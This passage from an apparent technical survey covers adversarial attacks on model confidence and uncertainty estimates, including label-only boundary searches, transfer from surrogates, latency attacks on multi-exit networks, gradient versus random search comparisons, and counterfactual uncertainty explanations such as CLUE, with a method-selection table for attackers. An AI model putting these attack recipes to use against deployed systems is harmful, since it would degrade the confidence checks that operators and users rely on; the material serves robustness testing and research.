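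| ResNet-50 | gradients | 0.196 | 0.729 |
| Ensemble | no attack | 0.028 | 0.920 |
| Ensemble | random search | 0.091 | 0.708 |
| Ensemble | gradients | 0.048 | 0.637 |

Direct random search on the ResNet-50 had lowered its mean confidence to 0.465, so the transferred version achieved about 30% of that drop. The attack must have changed many of the ensemble's labels, so the ensemble's low ECE of 0.048 is not a sign of resistance. ECE is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, so the ensemble's accuracy was at least 0.892 before the attack and at most 0.685 after it. ECE stayed small because accuracy and confidence fell together.

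This probably happened because the attack left the ViT nearly tied between two classes, so a small difference in the ResNet's scores could determine which class had the highest average. Galil and El-Yaniv's label check would have caught these cases.

Perturbations can transfer much less well between models that differ more. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave the image, question and answer to a separate model, which judged whether the answer was correct. On images perturbed to mislead the answering model, that model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one only about 5% of the time. The perturbations lowered the separate model's rate only from 65.5% to 57.1%, averaged over twelve pairs of models.

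A searcher who lacks the hidden model's training data can train a surrogate on the labels the model returns. Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, collected labels for half of the held-out validation images and for versions with added noise or altered brightness, at five strengths each. For 5,000 images this takes 55,000 queries, and the searcher can then reuse the surrogate for any number of attacks. A surrogate trained to match the model's labels may not match its confidence, but the Attack on Confidence Estimation needs only the signs of the surrogate's gradient.

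### Finding the boundary from labels

Label-only search begins with two inputs that get different labels. Suppose the model labels the original photograph "cat" and an image 8 units away "dog". Bisecting the line between them with ten queries locates a point where the label changes to within 0.008 units. If the label changes several times along the line, bisection finds one of those points, which may not be the nearest to the original.

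The distance to the boundary usually changes smoothly as the line turns. Hogan and Kailkhura (2018), in *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, use this to turn labels into a number that a search can minimise. They measure the distance in one direction, turn the line slightly at random and measure again. The difference between the two distances estimates a slope, as in the gradient methods for visible scores, and the search turns towards shorter distances. To save queries, they start each measurement from the previous distance, move outward or inward by 1% at a time until they cross the boundary, and then bisect. They were looking for a single perturbation that changes the labels of many images, but the same method works for one image.

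*HopSkipJump* avoids measuring a distance for every direction it tries. It follows the boundary in four steps:

1. Starting from any input with a different label, bisect towards the original until the point is just on the far side of the boundary.
2. Add many small random vectors to this point and query each result. Average the vectors, counting those that give the new label as positive and those that give the old label as negative. The average points roughly straight away from the boundary.
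3. Move in that direction, halving the step if necessary to keep the new label.
4. Bisect towards the original again, and repeat from step 2 until the distance stops shrinking.

*PredCoin* (2021), which proposes a defence against label-only attacks, reports that HopSkipJump was the best such attack at the time for both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances, with a budget of 5,000 queries.

Labels are surprisingly informative in step 2. If the boundary is flat nearby, the cosine between the average of $B$ labelled vectors and the true direction is about $\sqrt{2B/(2B+\pi n)}$ for $n$ input values. For a 32 by 32 colour image, 100 labels give a cosine of 0.14. Fifty pairs of exact scores also take 100 queries and give 0.13, though one-sided score differences would give 0.18. Far from the boundary, small changes never alter the label, so the same queries would provide no information about the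 direction. The method therefore has to keep returning to the boundary, and the direction it estimates there may differ from the best direction at the original input.

### Using a boundary search to change uncertainty

For an underconfidence attack, the searcher keeps the last point that still had the original label. This point lies just short of the boundary, where the margin is close to zero. If the search has found the nearest boundary point, every input closer to the original has the same label, so stopping just short of the boundary does not change the label.

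Moving the input to the decision boundary changes it more than many uncertainty targets require. In the logistic model, lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 takes only 37% of the distance to the boundary. Stopping there requires knowing the starting confidence and how confidence changes along the line.

Raising confidence is harder, because the label doesn't change when the search succeeds. The searcher would have to move the input, measure its new distance to the boundary and keep the move if that distance grew. With a method like HopSkipJump, each measurement could take thousands of queries.

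Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, against the separate models that judged answers. After the attack, a correct answer had a 0.601 chance of scoring above a wrong one, compared with 0.571 for the transferred perturbations and 0.480 for a search that could read scores. Using labels alone therefore gave no clear advantage over transfer. HopSkipJump could change only about half of the judgments within the perturbation limit. For the strongest pair of models, the judgments it failed to change started an average of 0.335 from the boundary, compared with 0.047 for those it changed.

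### Distance and stability as substitutes for confidence

A searcher can estimate the hidden model's confidence from its labels, using either the input's distance to the decision boundary or the share of slightly altered copies of the input that keep the same label. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) uses the second approach, adding random noise to each feature many times and averaging the labels. With language models, the searcher can ask the model for a confidence figure, as in *Confidence Elicitation* (2025).

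In a linear two-class model, distance and stability can each be calculated from the other for a given noise level. If an input is $d$ away from the boundary and each feature gets normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of noisy copies that keep the label is $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows this share for the logistic model with norm 2.

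| True confidence | Distance to boundary | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.85 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.997 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 0.997 | 0.87 |

In principle, all three noise levels rank the inputs correctly, but only σ = 0.85 makes the share of noisy copies that keep their label close to the true confidence. Finding that level requires already knowing some true scores. With too little noise, almost every copy keeps its label, and the searcher can't distinguish a confidence of 0.90 from one of 0.99.

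The estimate also takes many queries. With 100 copies and a true share of 0.90, its standard error is 0.03, so sampling error hides small improvements in confidence. The searcher generates the noise added to the copies, so it can always reuse the same noise for both inputs being compared, which makes the comparison more precise.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) provides some evidence that the substitutes work. It tests attacks that infer whether an example was in a model's training data, a task for which earlier attacks used confidence scores. An attack based on boundary distance did at least as well as the score-based one. On data other than images, an attack based on stability under noise came within four percentage points, using 10,000 queries. These tests show that the substitutes preserve useful differences between examples, but not how accurately they would measure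 the confidence of a single input.

### When the substitutes fail

Two models can give the same label to every input but report different confidence. *Temperature scaling*, a common recalibration method, divides all the raw scores by one constant. If a provider divides them by 2, a two-class prediction with confidence 0.90 falls to 0.75, but the decision boundary doesn't move, so every label stays the same. A search that uses only labels can't detect this change, however many labels it collects, so it can't target a particular confidence, such as a clinic's referral threshold.

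Distance can also rank inputs in the wrong order of confidence. In a deep network, an input with confidence 0.90 might lie 1.10 from the boundary, while another with confidence 0.99 lies only 1.00 away because the score changes faster around it. Like the margin, distance to the nearest boundary can't distinguish a near tie between two classes from a near tie among a hundred.

Stability under random noise can be misleading for images, because an image can look stable even when it is close to a decision boundary. Suppose an image has 3,072 values and the boundary is flat and 0.1 away at its nearest point. Random noise of 0.02 per value has a typical length of 1.1, eleven times that distance, but only the component towards the boundary can change the label, and that component is typically just 0.02. The label would change in fewer than one in a million noisy copies, so the image would look completely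 stable, even though a perturbation of just over 0.1 towards the boundary would change its label.

The substitutes are least reliable when a system computes confidence separately from its answer. Several of the scores that Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked come from small classifiers that take the model's internal state as input. The attack reversed these scores without changing a character of the answer, so a searcher who watched only the answers would have missed the change. When they also required the model's word probabilities to stay close to the originals, 62% of the effect on one such score remained.

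### Networks that stop once they are confident

A *multi-exit network* has extra classifiers attached to its earlier layers. If the first one is confident enough, or in some designs if its entropy is low enough, the network returns that classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it continues to the next exit. Easy images therefore take less time and energy, but a perturbation that lowers confidence at every exit removes the saving.

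A label-only searcher can also measure the delay. If the first exit normally returns a result in 2 milliseconds and the second in 5, a jump from 2 to 5 means that confidence at the first exit has dropped below its threshold. The searcher can bisect on that jump as it would on a change of label, provided network delays don't hide it. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that timing alone has been enough to guide attacks on services that return no probabilities.

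Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, introduced DeepSloth, an attack that pushes the output of every early exit towards equal probabilities for all classes. They measure a network's *efficacy*, which is close to 1 if most inputs stop very early and 0 if none do. With full access to the network and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03, DeepSloth lowered the efficacy of a multi-exit VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.01. Accuracy fell from 88% to 13%, but a version of the attack that slightly favoured the true label kept 81% accuracy with an efficacy of 0.02.

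Ordinary attacks don't slow multi-exit networks, because a confident mistake also triggers an early exit. An ordinary attack that targeted all the exits at once raised the VGG-16's efficacy to 0.85. Haque and Yang likewise found that ordinary adversarial examples made on single-exit surrogates did not slow multi-exit networks significantly. Low-confidence examples slowed them more.

Hong and colleagues tested DeepSloth without access to the hidden network by making the perturbations on surrogates. MSDNet, in the table, is a network designed from the start to have several exits.

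| Surrogate | Hidden network | Efficacy before | Efficacy after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | VGG-16 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 88% | 78% |
| VGG-16 | MSDNet | 0.89 | 0.87 | 85% | 73% |
| VGG-16, 10% of the training data | VGG-16 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 88% | 81% |
| VGG-16, 50% of the training data | VGG-16 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 88% | 72% |
| VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 88% | 83% |

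Knowing the architecture and half the training data reduced efficacy by less than half, while full access removed nearly all of it. A surrogate trained for a different task did slightly better than one trained on a tenth of the right data, perhaps because the early layers of image networks learn similar features across tasks.

The harm can be larger when a device handles easy images itself and sends the rest to a cloud server. In one such test, again with full access, DeepSloth raised the share of CIFAR-10 images sent to the cloud from 5% to 96% and the average response time from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. Hong and colleagues summarise the effect as a 1.5- to 5-fold amplification, but Gu and colleagues point out that this figure compares the added delay with the attacker's computing time per image, not with the normal response time.

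Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, class DeepSloth as a white-box attack and EREBA as a black-box one. Haque and Yang (2022) designed EREBA for networks that adapt their computation to the input. Because they regard inputs that raise energy use as transferring poorly between networks, EREBA measures the target network's energy use on different inputs, trains a model to predict it, and uses that model to construct inputs that should raise it.

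The learned model helps because energy use changes in steps. It jumps only when the network runs another block of layers, so small changes to the input usually leave it the same, as they do a rounded confidence score. A tester who holds the device can measure its energy use, but a remote user of a web service usually can't. Gu and colleagues report that EREBA increased energy use by up to 2,000%. That is 21 times the energy used on the original input, so the network must have processed that input with less than a twentieth of the energy it can use.

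## How black-box search compares with using the true gradient

Someone with a model's parameters can compute the slope of the confidence for every input value in one backward pass, which takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass. Estimating the same gradient with two-sided differences takes 6,144 queries for a 32 by 32 colour image. On many networks, gradient attacks therefore need less computation and find smaller changes, but random search sometimes does better.

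### Attacks that follow the gradient

The simplest gradient attack takes one signed step, as the Attack on Confidence Estimation does, but uses the model's own gradient. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient and projecting the input back within the budget each time. The attacker can use entropy instead of confidence. If the computer rounds a very high confidence to exactly 1, the computed gradient is zero, so differentiating the gap between the two highest raw scores is safer.

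With dropout switched on, each pass $s$ gives its own probability $p_s$ for the predicted label. The gradient of their variance $V$ over $S$ passes is

$$\nabla V = \frac{2}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(p_s-\bar p)\,\nabla p_s$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean. This gradient fades as the passes come to agree, which may be why Ledda and colleagues got better results by minimising the logarithm of the variance. They ran PGD on CIFAR-10 networks with three objectives, all meant to reduce uncertainty:

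- The *minimum variance attack* reduces the variance directly.
- The *auto-target attack* raises the average probability of the most likely wrong class.
- The *stabilizing attack* raises the average probability of the most likely class, whether or not it is correct.

The auto-target attack made the model less certain at first because the input had to cross the decision boundary before the new class could dominate, whereas the stabilizing attack doesn't need to cross one. On networks with dropout, the stabilizing attack lowered both entropy and variance more than the other two attacks, without reducing accuracy. Each attack took 150 steps with 30 dropout passes per step, or 4,500 gradients per image.

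With a budget of 8/255, the attacks reduced the variance to about $10^{-6}$ in ensembles of five networks, but only to about $10^{-4}$ in networks trained with dropout. Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles were the least robust method. The difference may not matter in practice, because these variances correspond to standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.01, and either would look like near-perfect agreement.

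Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more robust than single networks. With the true gradient and a budget of 0.0005, their Attack on Confidence Estimation raised the AURC (multiplied by 1,000, as in all the AURC figures here) to 269 for a single ResNet50, but only to 134 for an ensemble of ten. At a budget of 0.005, the ensemble's advantage was much smaller, with an AURC of 511 compared with 555 for the single network.

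### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Ledda and colleagues also attacked images unlike the training data. They tested networks trained only on the CIFAR-10 classes on a mixture of 600 CIFAR-10 images and 900 CIFAR-100 images. The networks could classify at most 40% of the mixture correctly, so they needed to reject the unfamiliar images. Before the attack, they did this adequately using their uncertainty estimates. As the perturbations to the unfamiliar images grew, the networks began to reject familiar images first.

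Another method in the test, *deterministic uncertainty quantification* (DUQ), needs only one pass. It stores a central point for each class in the network's internal representation and measures uncertainty as the distance from an input to the nearest one. Small perturbations made DUQ less useful, but larger ones did not reduce its accuracy to zero. Ledda and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images are hard to move close to a class's central point.

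The attack's settings could also explain the result. Ten steps of 0.001 can change a pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255, so the attack could not have used the full budget of 8/255. The attacks on dropout networks and ensembles had 150 steps of 0.002, which is more than enough to use all of it.

### Changing entropy and variance by attacking confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv tested, on dropout networks with a budget of 0.005, whether attacking the exact uncertainty measure a system uses does the most damage. One version of their attack differentiated that measure over all the dropout passes, and the other differentiated the ordinary confidence from a single pass without dropout. The table gives the AURC after each attack, where higher means more damage.

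| Measure the system uses | Network | Attack on that measure | Attack on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, 30 passes | MobileNetV2 | 588 | 623 |
| Entropy, 30 passes | VGG16 | 434 | 503 |
| Entropy, 10 passes | MobileNetV2 | 588 | 626 |
| Entropy, 10 passes | VGG16 | 521 | 408 |
| Variance, 10 passes | MobileNetV2 | 453 | 624 |
| Variance, 10 passes | VGG16 | 415 | 566 |

Attacking confidence did more damage in five of the six cases while using one gradient instead of 10 or 30. The stabilizing attack's success against variance supports the same conclusion.

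The logistic model shows why this can work. If the log-odds vary a little between passes, the variance of the probability is approximately $(p(1-p))^2$ times the variance of the log-odds. Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore divides the variance of the probability by about 83, and lowering it to 0.50 multiplies that variance by about 8, even if the variance of the log-odds stays the same. A black-box searcher who sees only the average probability can therefore also change the variance, but can't measure the change.

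### The same attack with and without the gradient

Galil and El-Yaniv's main experiment is the fairest comparison of attacks with and without access to the model's gradient. The two versions of their attack differ only in whether they use the gradient of the hidden model or of an ensemble of surrogates. The table gives the AURC on ImageNet.

| Hidden model | No attack | True gradient, ε = 0.0005 | True gradient, ε = 0.005 | Surrogates, ε = 0.005 | Worst possible |
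|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 70 | 269 | 555 | 437 | 582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 69 | 292 | 553 | 185 | 558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 90 | 377 | 625 | 237 | 638 |
| DenseNet161 | 67 | 261 | 522 | 210 | 566 |
| VGG16 | 81 | 362 | 572 | 208 | 617 |

With the true gradient and a budget of 0.005, the attack almost completely reversed EfficientNetB0's ranking of predictions by confidence. The AURC reached 553, which is possible only if at least about 89% of the model's most confident fifth of predictions were wrong.

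The attack also needed smaller changes when it used the true gradient. At this budget, the average step on EfficientNetB0 was 0.0026 with the true gradient and 0.0045 with surrogates. The surrogate attack needed a budget of 0.05 and an average step of 0.029 to reach an AURC of 301. The true-gradient attack reached an AURC of 292 with an average step of 0.00045, about 65 times smaller.

Saving the image in 8 bits would round a step this small down to zero, but it would round a step of 0.0025 up to a whole brightness level, which could change the label.

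The two versions need about the same amount of computation per image, except that the surrogate version computes ten gradients instead of one. The experiment measures how much the true gradient helps compared with a surrogate's, but doesn't include a random search that uses scores.

### A comparison that favours random search

Obadinma and colleagues ran both random search and PGD on the same models, and random search usually worked better. The table shows the mean confidence before and after their underconfidence attacks, both with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05.

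| Model and data | Before | Random search | Average queries | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.916 | 0.465 | 74 | 0.747 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.936 | 0.605 | 334 | 0.599 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 0.980 | 0.591 | 198 | 0.752 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.882 | 0.404 | 119 | 0.671 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.825 | 0.536 | 326 | 0.472 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 0.922 | 0.498 | 170 | 0.641 |

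PGD did better than random search only on Caltech-101, where random search often ran out of iterations. PGD did worst on Swin-Tiny, a small transformer that computes attention within local windows. It lowered that model's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.914 to 0.854, while random search lowered it to 0.501.

The comparison is uneven. Random search had up to 1,000 iterations, while PGD had ten steps, which took about as much computing as 30 queries. The steps were also large, at 5/255 per pixel value, and tended to change the label. To prevent this, Obadinma and colleagues randomly discarded 95% of each underconfidence update. They believe PGD did worse because the updates that change confidence most are also the most likely to change the label, so the attack could not use them.

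PGD would probably have worked better with a smaller step. To a first approximation, moving 5% of the pixel values by 5/255 changes confidence as much as moving all of them by a twentieth of that amount, but the perturbation is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times as long in $\ell_2$. The attack could also have halved any step that changed the label, as Galil and El-Yaniv's does. These results therefore show a weakness in one version of PGD but don't show that queries are more informative than gradients.

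Neither study reports how long its attacks took to run. A fair comparison would use the same objective and label rule for both methods and plot the uncertainty reached against the computation used. It would also report the smallest perturbation that reaches a fixed target uncertainty, which neither study measured.

### Models without a useful gradient

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds 40,000. Its confidence is constant between thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and finite differences with a small step also give zero. Suppose an applicant earns 38,000. Raising the income by 1,000 doesn't change the confidence, but raising it by slightly more than 2,000 might lift the confidence from 0.62 to 0.88. Random or genetic search can find this change if its steps are large enough.

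Access to a decision tree's parameters is still useful. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs, and moving each feature that is outside the box's range to the nearest edge gives the nearest point in the box. Checking every box with the desired confidence finds the exact minimum change. This becomes impractical for a model that combines hundreds of trees, because their boxes overlap to form too many regions to check.

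Preprocessing can block the gradient of an otherwise smooth network. Suppose a service rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels, spaced 0.067 apart, before classifying the image. The gradient through the rounding step is zero. A random search that moves pixel values by 0.05 can still change the network's input, because about three quarters of the moved values round to a different level. An attacker with full access can also get around the rounding by leaving it out when computing the gradient, then testing each step on the complete system.

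### Gradients that mislead

Even when a gradient is available, it can be a poor guide. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. During training, the network chooses a label, half the time at random, and gets a reward only if the label is correct. Training a six-layer network this way took about 300 minutes, compared with 20 for ordinary training. They then tried to change the labels the classifiers gave to CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy after these attacks.

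| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 3.5 | 14.3% | 65.5% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget 16/255 | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| Adaptive gradient attack, budget 7.0 | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Transfer from the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| Transfer from the reinforcement-learning network | 48.5% | 48.8% |

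The $\ell_\infty$ row shows that reinforcement learning doesn't make the network far more robust, even though the $\ell_2$ PGD results alone suggest that it does. Changing all 3,072 values by 16/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 3.48, which is within the $\ell_2$ budget of 3.5. If both rows describe the same trained network, its true accuracy at that budget is therefore at most 4.2%, not the 65.5% measured with the $\ell_2$ attack, which failed to find perturbations that existed.

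Zou and colleagues trace this failure to unstable gradients. During the attack, the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and about −0.2 for the other network, where successive steps therefore partly cancelled out. Each step had a length of 0.3, so the attack would reach its budget of 7.0 in 24 steps if they all pointed the same way, but 250 steps in unrelated directions would typically end only 4.7 from the start. The second network's gradients were also smaller, so each step had less effect.

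Methods that didn't use this network's own gradient avoided the problem. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network reduced this network's accuracy to 8.3%, while those computed on this network itself left it at 48.8%.

Zou and colleagues also report that Square Attack left accuracies of 11.6% for ordinary training and 12.0% for reinforcement learning. These figures come from AutoAttack, which normally runs each of its four attacks only on images where the earlier ones failed, so they are probably the accuracies left after all four. Even so, Square Attack seems to have succeeded on some images where three gradient-based attacks had failed.

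### What a failed gradient attack leaves open

A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, but an attack may fail either because the model is robust or because the attack is flawed. In the results of Obadinma and colleagues, a tester who ran only PGD on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 would have seen mean confidence fall to 0.747 and would not have known that it could fall to 0.465.

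Damage that shrinks as the budget grows is a warning sign, because the best attack never does less harm with a larger budget. When Galil and El-Yaniv attacked MobileNetV2's dropout variance through its confidence, the AURC fell from 624 at a budget of 0.005 to 445 at 0.05. The longer step had probably overshot, as in their surrogate attack on VGG16.

Robust labels would not show that an uncertainty estimate is robust either. Zou and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning network kept a higher predictive entropy under attack than the ordinary network, including on the images it got wrong. They take this as a sign that it is less prone to overconfident errors. However, they designed their attacks to change labels, not to lower entropy, and the network's gradients hindered those attacks. An attack on entropy, ideally one that doesn't depend on those gradients, would be a better test.

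### Choosing a method

The table gives a suggested starting point for each kind of access and model. A tester with full access should also run a random search, because it can succeed where the gradient fails.

| Access | Model or output | Method to try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | One smooth network | PGD on the raw-score gap, halving steps that change the label | Large or unstable steps can hide a weakness |
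| Full | Dropout network or ensemble | PGD on the average probability of the predicted label | Entropy and variance need measuring afterwards |
| Full | One decision tree | Exact check of every region | Impractical for large collections of trees |
| Full | Network behind rounding or similar preprocessing | PGD that leaves out the blocked step, tested on the whole system | The substitute gradient may be inaccurate |
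| Full | Network with unstable gradients | Random search, and gradients from a surrogate | Needs more queries or a second model |
| Scores | Image network | Random search with square-shaped changes | Rarely finds the smallest change |
| Scores | Smooth model with a few numerical features | Finite differences | Fails if the scores are heavily rounded |
| Scores | Trees or categorical features | Random or genetic search with large steps | May miss small sufficient changes |
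| Rounded or noisy scores | Any | Large steps, with repeated queries if the scores are noisy | Cannot detect small improvements |
| Labels only | A similar surrogate is available | Surrogate gradient with a label check | Depends on how similar the surrogate is |
| Labels only | No surrogate | Boundary search | Suits lowering confidence much better than raising it |
| No queries | A surrogate is available | Surrogate gradient | Cannot check whether the label changed |

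## Finding changes that a person can interpret

The smallest change that makes a classifier confident often doesn't help a person understand what it was uncertain about. Antorán and colleagues show this with a handwritten digit that was hard for a network to classify. They moved the image one step in the direction that lowers entropy fastest. The network became confident, but the new image looked noisy and didn't explain the original uncertainty.

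The number of pixels helps explain this. Suppose a logistic model with weights of norm 2 reads an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and all 784 weights are equally large. Raising its confidence from 0.60 to 0.95 requires increasing the log-odds by 2.54. Changing every pixel by 0.045, or about 12 of the 255 brightness levels, is enough if each change is in the direction that raises confidence. No single pixel matters much, so a person can't single out any part of the change as the reason.

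An explanation also has to be *plausible*, meaning that it resembles real inputs. Limits on each feature can rule out an applicant aged −10, but they still allow a 20-year-old who has spent 15 years in the same job.

### How CLUE searches

Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), the method of Antorán and colleagues, searches only among the outputs of a generative model. The model is a *variational autoencoder*, trained on inputs like the ones the classifier sees. It represents each input by a short list of numbers, the *latent code*. Codes near those of real inputs usually decode to something realistic. The search runs as follows:

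1. Encode the uncertain input $x_0$ to get a starting code $z$.
2. Decode $z$ into an input $g(z)$.
3. Run the classifier on $g(z)$ and compute its entropy $\mathcal{H}$.
4. Add a weighted $\ell_1$ distance between $g(z)$ and the original input.
5. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to $z$, through both the classifier and the decoder, and adjust $z$ to lower the sum.
6. Repeat from step 2 up to 35 times, stopping early if progress stalls, and decode the final code.

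The quantity that the search minimises is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=\mathcal{H}(g(z))+\lambda\,\|g(z)-x_0\|_1$$

For the uncertain digit, CLUE produced a plausible digit with the lower part redrawn. To show what changed in an image, Antorán and colleagues square each pixel's change and keep its sign, so a change of 0.8 becomes 0.64 and a change of 0.1 becomes 0.01. For tabular data, they highlight every changed category and every numerical feature that moved by at least 15 percentile points of the training data.

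The autoencoder can distort the explanation because it reproduces its input imperfectly, and the errors may remove whatever was unusual. When Antorán and colleagues used small autoencoders, encoding and decoding an uncertain digit significantly lowered its entropy before any search. The explanation then highlighted details that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce, whether or not they had made the classifier unsure. Larger autoencoders led to smaller changes with equally low final entropy. A user can check for this problem by comparing the classifier's uncertainty on the original input and on the unmodified reconstruction.

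### A test with a known answer

Low entropy alone doesn't show that an explanation is right, since the noisy digit had low entropy too. Antorán and colleagues therefore built a test in which they knew the true uncertainty:

1. They trained a generative model on a real data set and treated it as the truth.
2. They sampled artificial data from it, and trained a classifier and an autoencoder on those samples.
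3. They ran CLUE on new artificial inputs about which the classifier was uncertain.
4. They used the first model to calculate how ambiguous the original and changed inputs really were.

For aleatoric uncertainty, they measured how far the true entropy fell. Epistemic uncertainty has no true value outside the classifier, so they measured how far the classifier's error fell, using the first model's labels as the correct answers. A change that only exploits a weakness in the classifier should not reduce either the true entropy or the error.

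The test included two other methods. Local Sensitivity takes a single gradient step from the original input. U-FIDO picks some features and replaces them with values that a generative model predicts from the rest. The score in the table combines the uncertainty removed and the $\ell_1$ distance, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Two of the data sets, on law students' grades and wine quality, involve predicting a number instead of a class.

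| Data set (number of features) | Uncertainty | Local Sensitivity | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students (4) | epistemic | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Law students (4) | aleatoric | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Reoffending (7) | epistemic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Reoffending (7) | aleatoric | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Wine (11) | epistemic | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Wine (11) | aleatoric | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
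| Credit (23) | epistemic | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Credit (23) | aleatoric | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Digits (784) | epistemic | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Digits (784) | aleatoric | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Under the score's definition, a method that changed nothing would get 0.71. Local Sensitivity did little or no better than that in six of the ten rows, and no method did better than 0.71 on the epistemic uncertainty of the reoffending data.

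CLUE was the best method in four rows and U-FIDO in another four, so the table doesn't show that CLUE is better in general. CLUE's advantage is clear on the digits, where searching over individual features is hardest. CLUE did better when Antorán and colleagues replaced the distance with a measure of plausibility, the changed input's probability under the true model. They count eight wins out of ten on that measure, but their table shows six wins and a tie.

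### Whether CLUE helped people

Antorán and colleagues also tested whether CLUE's explanations help people predict when a model will be uncertain. Each question showed one input on which the model was uncertain and a similar one on which it was certain. Participants then judged whether the model would be certain about a third. Four groups of ten machine-learning graduate students each answered 18 questions about the law-student and reoffending data. The groups differed only in where the certain example came from.

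| Source of the certain example | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Another person's choice of a similar real case | 62.2% |
| Random real case | 61.7% |
| Local Sensitivity | 52.8% |

CLUE's lead is large, but each percentage is based on 180 answers from only ten people, and answers from the same person are not independent. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that this may violate the assumptions of their significance tests. The inputs had at most seven features, so the result may not hold for photographs or long application forms.

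In one question, the uncertain and certain examples differed in race, in whether the person had reoffended before, and in the number of prior convictions. Such a comparison can help an auditor see what a model relies on, but the person concerned can't change any of these features.

### Several explanations, or faster ones

A single explanation may involve a change that the person can't make. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, extend CLUE to produce several explanations. Their first version, δ-CLUE, keeps the latent code within a distance δ of the original input's code and starts the search from many random points, but many searches end at nearly the same explanation.

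A second version, ∇-CLUE, searches for a set of explanations together and rewards diversity. For example, one ambiguous digit could become a clear 7 or a clear 9. The reward is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance between two of the explanations. For a set of two, the reward is $1-1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and close to 1 if they are far apart. With sets of ten, the reward made the explanations more varied but slightly raised their average uncertainty.

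The third version, GLAM-CLUE, does most of its computation in advance. For the digit 4, it learns a single shift in the latent code that moves uncertain 4s towards 4s the classifier is certain about. To explain a new uncertain 4, the user encodes it, adds the shift and decodes the result. After 17.6 seconds of training, GLAM-CLUE took 0.024 seconds per digit, compared with 4.68 seconds for CLUE. The classifier labelled 98% of GLAM-CLUE's results as 4s, against 87% for CLUE, which doesn't hold the label fixed.

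Using one shift for all 4s is faster but less detailed, because the shift describes what uncertain 4s tend to have in common and can miss what is odd about a particular one. Ley and colleagues got better results when they trained the shift on CLUE's explanations, which they had to generate first. They did not test any of the three versions on people.

### Changing named features while the label stays fixed

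When a table has a few named features, a person can read changes to them without an autoencoder. Le and colleagues search over the features directly. They minimise the sum of a weighted $\ell_1$ distance and the gap between the new score and the user's threshold. The score must pass the threshold, and the label must stay the same.

In the income example described earlier, the user asks why a service worker's score of 57.8% isn't below 45%. The score is the margin. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, gives the formula $|2P-1|$, where $P$ is the probability of one of the two classes. A score of 57.8% therefore means a confidence of about 0.79, and a score below 45% means a confidence below 0.725, which is possible with two classes.

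| Occupation | Score (margin) | Confidence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service (original) | 57.8% | 0.79 | 1.32 |
| Skilled specialty | 42.1% | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Manager | 30.1% | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The predicted label is the same in all three rows, and both alternatives meet the user's request. Le and colleagues show the user both in their table and give "Manager" as their main answer. If the two changes of occupation count as equally large, "Skilled specialty" is the better answer under their own objective, because its score is closer to 45%.

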